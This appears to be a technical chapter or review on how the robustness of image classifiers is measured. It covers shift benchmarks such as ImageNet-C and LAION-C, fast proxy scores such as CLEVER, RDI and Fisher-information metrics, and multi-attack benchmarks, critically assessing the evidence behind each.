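### When ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

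The regular trend behind effective robustness is common. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on data like the training data. They rescaled both accuracies with the function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line.

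| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 | 162 |

Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but rarely off it. A tester who knows the line for a particular shift can therefore predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its plain accuracy, which takes one pass per image to measure. But each shift has its own line, and fitting it takes many models and labelled images from the new environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reduces the need for labels by predicting accuracy after the shift from how often pairs of models give the same answer.

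The linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. In one task, finding tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. Miller and colleagues also found weaker trends for Gaussian noise, and on some wildlife photographs the trend depended on whether a model had first trained on ImageNet.

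The relationship can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant input features, can make more accurate models do worse after a shift. For models that process both images and text, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Without data from the new environment, a developer can't tell whether accuracy there is linearly related to accuracy on the original test set.

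### How fixed test sets go stale

A fixed test set is informative only while its changes are new to the models. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions but allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise. Later work found that some training methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because their distortions resembled the ones in the test.

Training on web images weakens ImageNet-C as a test of robustness, even if nobody intends it. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such pictures before, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it can handle unfamiliar ones. Modern models' scores also plateaued on a version of ImageNet-C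 with 16 broad classes, so the test hardly distinguished between them. Researchers still use the original to compare new models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness in its comparison, along with gains of 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet over the previous best model trained without labels.

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions they considered too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches from other pictures ("stickers"). The set has about 131,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

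| Model or person | ImageNet | LAION-C | Mosaic | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2 | 34.9 | 38.1 |
| Best person | not given | 55.2 | 58.0 | 35.7 |
| Average person | not given | 47.0 | 50.8 | 29.1 |

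GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the table does show that LAION-C can separate models that score similarly on ImageNet. EVA-G and ViT-H are 1.2 points apart on ImageNet and 10.2 points apart on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so the two benchmarks rank about one in six pairs of models in opposite order.

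A high score on LAION-C doesn't always mean that a model recognises the object. At the highest level of the sticker distortion, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models classify the image from the visible background. The benchmark's distortions are also deliberately artificial, because realistic ones are probably already in the training data. So a model's accuracy on mosaics, for example, is at best indirect evidence of how accurate it will be in an unfamiliar kind of fog.

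LAION-C can become outdated in the same way as ImageNet-C. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on about 336,000 other images with the same six distortions. The model's average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%.

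## Fast scores that need no attack

Attacks and proofs can take thousands of passes per image, and fixed test sets measure only average robustness. Several research groups have therefore looked for a proxy score, a quantity that is quick to compute and should rise and fall with adversarial robustness. Some proxy scores use the network's slope near each image, while others use its confidence or how it groups images internally. Computing these scores doesn't involve searching for adversarial examples, so testers can trust them only as far as they agree with tests that do.

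### CLEVER and the steepest slope nearby

CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz bound on the minimum distance. This bound is the lead of the chosen class over a rival, divided by the steepest slope of that lead near the image. One forward pass gives the lead, but the steepest slope is hard to find. Sampling slopes at random points will almost certainly miss it, and dividing by a smaller slope gives a distance that is too large.

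Weng and colleagues estimated the missing part with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. According to its central theorem, the largest of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can follow only three families of distributions. If the slopes near an image have an upper limit, the reverse Weibull family is the natural choice, because its values also have one:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y) ÷ b)^c ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

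G(y) is the probability that the maximum is at most y, and b and c set the spread and shape of the distribution. The upper limit a serves as the estimate of the steepest slope. The calculation for one image and one rival class goes as follows:

1. Choose a norm and a radius R. Weng and colleagues used R = 5.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the image, and compute the slope of the lead at each.
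3. Keep the largest of these slopes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 maxima.
5. Fit the reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off a.
6. Return the lead divided by a, or R if that is smaller.

Suppose the lead is 10, the largest sampled slope is 4.7 and the fitted limit is 5. CLEVER returns 10 ÷ 5 = 2, while dividing by the largest sampled slope would give 2.13.

To get a score that covers every wrong class, the tester repeats the calculation for each one and keeps the lowest result. This takes about 9.2 million passes per image with ten classes, and about a billion with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Weng and colleagues computed ImageNet scores for three wrong classes per image, on 100 images.

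The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images. Weng and colleagues checked the scores themselves against the changes found by a strong attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for any wrong class. Defensive distillation and bounded ReLU are early defences.

| Dataset and network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER |
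|---|---|---|
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, no defence | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Every average CLEVER score is below the attack's distance, as a lower bound should be. But the two measures rank the networks differently. The undefended MNIST network comes second by the attack and last by CLEVER, and the top two CIFAR-10 networks swap places. The attack may partly explain the difference, since its distances can be too large.

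The scores for particular rival classes are less reassuring, because some exceed the size of a change that fools the network, which a true lower bound can never do. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the most likely wrong class, CLEVER averaged 0.599, more than twice the 0.262 that the attack found. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded the attack's distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the rival class. The excess was fairly small there, and on two other ImageNet networks it occurred on at most 4% of images.

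### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put the general objection in one sentence: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also showed how to make the estimate fail completely. Take an undefended network and put a staircase function in front of it that rounds each pixel up to the next of 255 levels:

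h(x) = ⌈255 · x⌉ ÷ 255

Ordinary digital images already use these levels, so the network classifies them as before. But the staircase, like any defence that rounds its inputs, has zero slope almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. With the cap in step 6, CLEVER returns R, the highest possible score, even though the network is as fragile as before.

CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. If an input has a single feature and the ramps take up one billionth of its range, there is only about a 0.05% chance that any of 512,000 random samples lands on a ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, so narrowing them raises the true Lipschitz constant and makes random sampling less likely to find it.

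This is gradient masking, which can also arise by accident when units in a network saturate and a computer rounds their slopes to zero. Because CLEVER doesn't detect gradient masking, a tester who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, so saturated output probabilities don't affect it. It also samples slopes over a neighbourhood of the image, so it is likely to sample beyond a small region of masked gradients. For a layer like the staircase, they used the backward-pass substitution from adaptive attacks, computing gradients as if the layer left its input unchanged.

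The test used a 121-layer ImageNet network and two transformations that mask gradients. The transformations no longer raised the average score, which for the most probable wrong class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 after reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

The correction works only if the tester can see inside the network and knows which layer masks the gradient. Weng and colleagues accept the first condition because they intend CLEVER for a network's designers. In their experiment, they had added the masking layers themselves, so they knew where the masking was. A tester who suspects masking but cannot locate it has the same problem with CLEVER as with an attack. The reply also does not resolve Goodfellow's general objection, because the Inception-v3 scores were too high on many images even without deliberate masking.

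The same paper introduced a second version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the slope s at the image itself and an estimate H of the greatest curvature nearby:

distance = (−s + √(s² + 2 · H · lead)) ÷ H

With a lead of 10, a slope of 4 and a curvature of 2, the distance is about 1.74. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently better. Both gave average scores about one-seventh to one-quarter of the distances the attack found.

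### ROBY, RDI and the distances between classes

ROBY and RDI use feature vectors instead of slopes. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image in one of its last layers. If the vectors within each class lie close together and different classes lie far apart, most images should be far from a class boundary, so an attacker would need a larger change to push an image across.

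Jin, Chen and colleagues proposed ROBY in 2020. For each pair of classes, it adds the average distances of the vectors from their own class centres and subtracts the distance between the two centres. The score is the average over all pairs, and a lower score should mean a more robust network. ROBY reportedly takes about 1% as long as an attack.

ROBY also rescales its distances so that the smallest within a network becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *RDI* that this makes scores from different networks hard to compare. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 10, 20 and 30 in another both become 0, 0.5 and 1.

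Their replacement, the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), avoids the rescaling:

1. Run each test image through the network once, and record its feature vector and predicted class.
2. Average the vectors in each predicted class to find the class centres, and average the class centres to find the overall centre.
3. Compute IntraD, the average distance of the vectors from their class centre, averaged over all classes.
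4. Compute InterD, the average distance of the class centres from the overall centre.
5. Combine the two:

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) ÷ max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust network. If InterD is 4, RDI is 0.75 when IntraD is 1 and 0.25 when IntraD is 3. The calculation uses predicted classes, so it doesn't need labelled images.

RDI takes little more time than measuring plain accuracy. It took 4.4 seconds on average across six networks and five image datasets, about one thirtieth of the 133.4 seconds that PGD took. ROBY is almost as fast with ten classes, at about 4 seconds. With 200 classes it took 220 seconds, compared with 8.8 for RDI, because the number of class pairs that ROBY compares rises from 45 to 19,900.

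Song and colleagues tested 36 combinations of network and dataset, covering five image datasets and one speech dataset. They report that on every dataset, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as their accuracy under attack. For the image datasets, this accuracy was the average over four attacks. ROBY's ranking differed from the attack ranking on at least one dataset. Almost all adversarially trained networks also had a higher RDI than the same networks after ordinary training.

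However, each dataset had only five to seven networks. On CIFAR-100, plain accuracy ranks them in the same order as RDI, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it only swaps two adjacent networks. RDI therefore added almost nothing to plain accuracy on these two datasets. On the other image datasets, plain accuracy didn't predict the order.

### The attack behind RDI's perfect ranking

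The evidence for a proxy score is only as reliable as the attack used to check it. In the RDI experiments on CIFAR-10, the PGD attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025. Those steps could move each pixel at most 0.025 from its starting value, a quarter of the limit. A random starting point could make the total change larger, but the steps would still control at most 0.025 of it.

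The results also suggest that the PGD attack was weak. The six CIFAR-10 networks kept between 9% and 27% accuracy under it without any special training. The ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard has zero robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, less than a third of the 0.1 used here. PGD also succeeded on fewer images than Square Attack on all six networks, even though Square Attack had only 200 tries per image instead of its usual 5,000. PGD's short steps are enough to explain this, although such a result can also be a sign of gradient masking.

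A full-strength attack with a limit of 0.1 would probably fool all six networks on nearly every image, leaving almost no differences in robustness for RDI to predict. The ranking that RDI matched may therefore reflect how quickly a weak attack makes progress on each network, rather than which network is more robust.

On the other image datasets, the PGD steps were long enough to reach the limit. But for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, that limit was only 0.01, about a third of 8/255.

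RDI also uses only unaltered images, a limitation that a stronger attack would not remove. Two networks that compute the same feature vectors for the test images get the same RDI, even if one changes its answer after the slightest alteration to an image. RDI can therefore predict robustness only if training happens to produce well-separated classes and robustness together.

### GREAT Score and the scale of the logits

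Zaitang Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho proposed GREAT Score in 2023. It uses a generative model to create synthetic images and runs each one through the classifier once. If p_y is the probability for the correct class, the score for an image is

√(π/2) · max(0, p_y − largest other probability)

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this gives 1.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88. Averaging these values over all the synthetic images is meant to give an ℓ2 distance within which attacks fail on average. Because the calculation needs only output probabilities, it also works for online services whose networks outsiders can't inspect.

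The scale of the logits, which can weaken cross-entropy attacks, also distorts this score. If the logits are large enough, almost every winning probability is close to 1, and each correctly classified image scores about 1.25, the maximum, however fragile the network is. Li, Chen and Ho also describe a calibrated version that adjusts the scale to match distances found by an attack, so the tester has to run one.

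### The Fisher-information metric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, combine confidence with slope. Their metric measures how far a small change δ in the image can shift the network's output probabilities. The size of the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately ½ · δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix:

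F(x) = sum over all classes k of p_k · (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F(x), written ‖F(x)‖, measures how sensitive the probabilities are in the worst direction. Zhang and colleagues propose two scores for a network. One is the average of ‖F(x)‖ over the test images, where lower should mean more robust. The other is the average of 1 ÷ ‖F(x)‖, where higher should.

With only two classes, the eigenvalue has a simple form. If g is the lead of one class over the other and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g)) is its probability, then

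‖F(x)‖ = p · (1 − p) · ‖∇g‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a confident network, so the metric also depends on the scale of the logits. In the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4), doubling the weights and constant doubles every lead but changes no decision.

| Lead | Minimum ℓ2 distance | ‖F(x)‖ | ‖F(x)‖ after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 6.2 | 24.8 |

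Doubling makes the first image look about 5,500 times less sensitive and the second about four times more sensitive, although neither distance has changed. A few very confident images can also distort the average of 1 ÷ ‖F(x)‖. The first image contributes about 880 to that average before doubling and almost 5 million after it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with 20-step attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives attack success rates in percent. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

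| Network | CW success | PGD success | Average of ‖F(x)‖ | Average of 1 ÷ ‖F(x)‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.6 | 94.8 | 2.18 | 5.2 |
| ResNet18 | 23.0 | 89.2 | 0.77 | 124.6 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.4 | 97.0 | 0.61 | 77.4 |
| VGG16 | 14.3 | 56.0 | 0.09 | 97,686 |

The two scores disagree on whether ResNet18 or ViT-B-16 is more robust, even though both summarise the same eigenvalues. The average of 1 ÷ ‖F(x)‖ ranks the networks in the same order as CW. But PGD succeeded more often than CW on every network, so its estimate of robustness is tighter, and it ranks ViT-B-16 as the least robust of the four. Zhang and colleagues disregard the PGD results because training used a different attack, which is a weak reason because a network that resists only the attack it trained on isn't robust.

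Zhang and colleagues also derived a theoretical ranking from the layers of each architecture. From least to most robust, it was DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. In the experiment, however, VGG16 was the most robust by both attacks and both Fisher scores. The theory compares upper bounds on sensitivity, and they acknowledge that a network's actual weights can change the order.

The metric doesn't save time either. On CIFAR-100, the version that uses gradients took 3.2 times as long as PGD for a ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for a ViT-B-16. A version that needs only output probabilities was somewhat faster than PGD on the ResNet18 and slower on the ViT-B-16. Its values were hundreds of times smaller than those of the gradient version because it tries random directions, which almost never point close to the worst direction in an image with thousands of pixel values.

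Zhang and colleagues present the metric as a diagnostic for why a network is fragile, not as a replacement for attacks. They did not run it on the full RobustBench leaderboard, partly because that would have required too much computation.

### The lead as a score for single images

One forward pass gives the lead of the chosen class. That lead alone is enough to identify a network's fragile decisions if images with larger leads also have larger minimum distances. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues called this property margin consistency in 2024. A two-class linear classifier has it exactly, because each image's minimum distance is its lead divided by the same constant.

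In a deep network the slope varies from image to image, so a larger lead doesn't always mean a larger distance. Suppose three images have leads of 2, 4 and 6, and the slope near each is about 100. Their distances are then about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, in the same order as the leads. If the slope near the second image is about 400 instead, its distance falls to about 0.01, and it becomes the most fragile of the three.

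Ngnawé and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.86 between leads and distances in robustly trained networks, but for some networks the relationship was too weak to use. A tester therefore has to attack a sample of images first to check whether a network is margin-consistent. If it is, users can flag fragile decisions with almost no extra computation.

Margin consistency compares images within one network. It doesn't make leads comparable between networks, because they too depend on the scale of the logits.

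### What a comparison of 1,344 networks found

Most proxy scores have been checked on only a handful of networks, often by the people who proposed them. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and compared more than 20 measures on them. The networks covered every combination of three architectures, four training methods and several other settings, such as batch size and extra data. The measures included margins, gradient lengths and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but not CLEVER, ROBY or RDI.

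They mainly asked how much robustness a network loses between training images and new ones. The loss can be large. Some networks withstood PGD on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images. In an appendix, they examined whether the measures, computed on training images, also predict robust accuracy on test images.

Kim and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 means the measures rank 72% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0 means they do so for half the pairs, as expected by chance.

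| Measure | Needs attacked images | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No | 0.02 |
| Gradient length with respect to the pixels | No | −0.17 |
| Gradient length with respect to the weights | No | 0.37 |
| Inverse squared margin on clean images | No | 0.44 |
| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | Yes | −0.40 |
| Inverse squared margin on attacked images | Yes | 0.61 |
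| Effect of random weight changes on errors under attack | Yes | 0.61 |

The best measure that needs no attack, the inverse margin, reached a correlation of only 0.44. Its sign is the opposite of what a simple theory would predict, because networks with smaller margins on clean images tended to be more robust. A score that rises with the margin would have ranked many of these networks in the wrong order. The Lipschitz constant has the expected sign, since steeper networks tended to be less robust, but this version uses an attack, PGD, to find the steepest change.

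A measure can also work for one training method but not across several. Boundary thickness measures how much room a network leaves between confident predictions for different classes. Earlier researchers had proposed it as a predictor of how much robustness a network loses on new images, but had tested it only on networks with standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation for such networks, but almost none once they included networks trained with ordinary training or two other kinds of adversarial training.

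These correlations also depend on the reference attack, which was PGD with ten steps. Kim and colleagues estimated that using AutoAttack instead would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 RobustBench networks, they used both attacks to measure how much robustness fell from training to test images. Plotted against each other, the two sets of results lay almost on a straight line, with two exceptions.

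Research on ordinary accuracy has run into the same difficulty. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures meant to predict how much accuracy a network loses on new images. None worked in every setting it tested, and the paper warned that averages can hide the settings where a measure fails.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Even a high correlation doesn't mean that a score can pick the best network. Suppose we have ten weak networks, ten moderate ones and ten strong ones, and a score always ranks the three groups correctly but orders the networks within each group at random.

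Spearman's rank correlation, another common measure of agreement, uses the difference d between each network's true rank and its rank by the score:

1 − 6 · (sum of all d²) ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

If the ranking within a tier of ten is random, the squared rank differences sum to 165 on average, so the three tiers together give 495. With n = 30, the average correlation is 1 − 2,970 ÷ 26,970 ≈ 0.89. But the ranking among the ten strong networks is still random, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring one has a one in ten chance of getting the most robust network.

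Kendall's τ is lower for the same score. Of the 435 pairs of networks, 300 come from different tiers, and the score orders all of them correctly. It orders half of the other 135 correctly on average, so those pairs cancel out and τ averages 300 ÷ 435 ≈ 0.69. Two papers can therefore report correlations of 0.89 and 0.69 for equally good scores.

Kim and colleagues' data show this effect. One of their measures, how much random weight changes affect errors under attack, had a τ of 0.61 with robust accuracy across all the networks, but an average of only 0.29 when they compared networks with the same training method. Much of the overall correlation came from the clear difference in this measure between robust and non-robust networks. The inverse margin on clean images, by contrast, averaged 0.47 within training methods, slightly above its overall 0.44.

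A score that separates only the tiers can still save computation. In the example, a developer could discard the 20 weaker networks and run a strong attack on the other ten. But the networks near the top of a leaderboard are usually all in the strongest tier, where such a score ranks them no better than chance.

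## Comparing across kinds of change and across tasks

Most robustness scores cover one kind of change, usually a small change in one norm. A deployed network may also receive warped, recoloured or foggy images. A general measure would have to test every kind of change, unless robustness to one kind predicted robustness to the others. The ranking of classifiers can change from one norm to another, even when they are linear, and attacks that don't use norms produce larger disagreements.

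### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

An accuracy of 40% under a fog attack is hard to interpret alone, because the fog may be thin or so thick that no network could see through it. In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed comparing each model with a network that had trained against the same attack. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), uses six sizes of an attack A:

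UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the tested model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a reference network reached at that size after adversarial training on A. If the model's six accuracies add up to 180 and the reference network's to 360, the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance. A model with a better architecture than the reference network's can score above 100.

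*Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, warns that testing too narrow a range of distortion sizes can reverse the conclusion. Kang and colleagues begin at the largest size that barely affects an adversarially trained network and double it until that network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people. From these sizes they keep the six at which the reference accuracies best match those for ℓ∞, so that all attacks are about equally hard.

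The mUAR metric averages scores for six attacks other than the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 ones: ℓ1, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. Unlike the random fog and snow in ImageNet-C, these attacks use gradients to find the most harmful version of each change. With 200 steps at each of six sizes, the six attacks take 7,200 steps per image.

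The next table shows scores for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes after different kinds of training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
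| Against ℓ2 changes up to 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes predicts robustness to the other attacks only up to a point. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 raises every robustness score compared with ordinary training. Increasing the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers mUAR by almost 5, so a tester who measured only ℓ∞ would pick the network that is worse against unexpected attacks. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

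### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues named their benchmark ImageNet-UA. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt it around eight attacks, including pixelation, overlaid wood grain and coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"). They replaced mUAR with a simpler score, UA2, the average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks at one medium strength. All figures in the table are percentages, and the ℓ∞ column uses PGD at 4/255.

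| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 |

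The first network has no robustness to ℓ∞ changes, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against such changes. The two ConvNeXt networks have similar UA2 scores, one because it withstands JPEG attacks and the other because it withstands warping. DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, had the highest UA2, at 27.7%.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a correlation between UA2 and robustness to norm-limited attacks, so a model's ℓ∞ score gives some information about its robustness to other kinds of change. They also found that ImageNet-C scores correlate with accuracy under random versions of their attacks, while accuracy under the optimised versions behaves more like accuracy under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

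### MultiRobustBench

The largest comparison of this kind, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attack settings. The types include changes limited by each of three norms, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by a measure of how different two images look.

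The main score, the competitiveness ratio, is a defence's accuracy in each setting divided by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that setting, multiplied by 100. One leaderboard averages the ratio over all settings, and the other uses the lowest.

| Leaderboard | Top entry's training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
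| Worst case | Changes limited by visual difference | 72.47 | 3.30 |

No defence ranks in the top three for both average and worst-case scores. The three with the best worst-case scores rank fourth, fifth and sixth on average, and have the lowest clean accuracy of all 16. A worst-case score of 3.30 means that the defence's accuracy is below 3.3% in at least one setting. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10 and it would lead the worst-case ranking.

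Much of the difficulty comes from the elastic attack, which warps an image by moving its pixels rather than changing their brightness. No defence scored above 38.48 against it. Longer training raised the average score of the networks Dai and colleagues trained themselves but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became less robust to elastic attacks. Extra training data raised the average and left the worst case about the same.

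Dai and colleagues also report a stability constant. It is the largest change in accuracy per point of difference in difficulty between an attack used in training and another of similar difficulty. For the six entries at the top of the two leaderboards, it ranges from 1.75 to 5,823. If two such attacks differ by 0.02 points in difficulty and a model's accuracy under them differs by 40 points, the constant is at least 2,000, so a near-tie in difficulty can dominate the score.

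The benchmark requires so much computation that it is limited to small images. Even for CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four components for the three norms, so the true accuracies may be lower than reported.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that networks trained from scratch often struggle to resist many attacks evenly. Developers therefore fine-tune them, for example by training more on the attack the network currently resists least, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many attacks. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training can reduce robustness to some natural shifts.

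### When resisting one change means failing on another

These conflicts could be a fault of current training methods, or they could lie in the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple kind of data they are unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

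- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability, for example 95%.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean η · y, where η = α ÷ √d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature then predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who may move every feature by 2η = 0.04 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that their sum predicts the wrong label, but can move the strong feature by only 0.04. An ℓ1 attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but can lower the weak features' sum, which averages 200, by only 2. The table gives the accuracy (%) of three classifiers on this data.

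| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ up to 0.04 | ℓ1 up to 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Nothing (always answers +1) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, however complicated, can average more than 50% accuracy on this data under these two attacks. They also proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

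The theorem depends on attack limits large enough to reverse each kind of feature. If the ℓ∞ limit were 0.01 instead of 0.04, a classifier that sums the weak features would still be right 84% of the time under that attack, and the conflict would largely disappear. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data is much simpler than real data. Real pictures don't divide neatly into one strong feature and thousands of independent weak ones.

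Their experiments suggest a milder conflict in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. If there were no conflict, a single network could withstand both attacks on up to 66.2% of the images. The best network trained on both withstood them on 61.1%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about 5 points. On MNIST, a network trained against three norms at once withstood attacks on only about half the digits, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients.

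An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each picture, and fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Testing each kind separately therefore doesn't measure robustness to combinations.

### Changes that should alter the answer

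A model can also be too stable, keeping its old answer when a small change alters an image's true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models worse on images changed in this way. They also produced changes that fell within a model's certified limit but led people to give the image a different label, so the certificate guaranteed a wrong answer.

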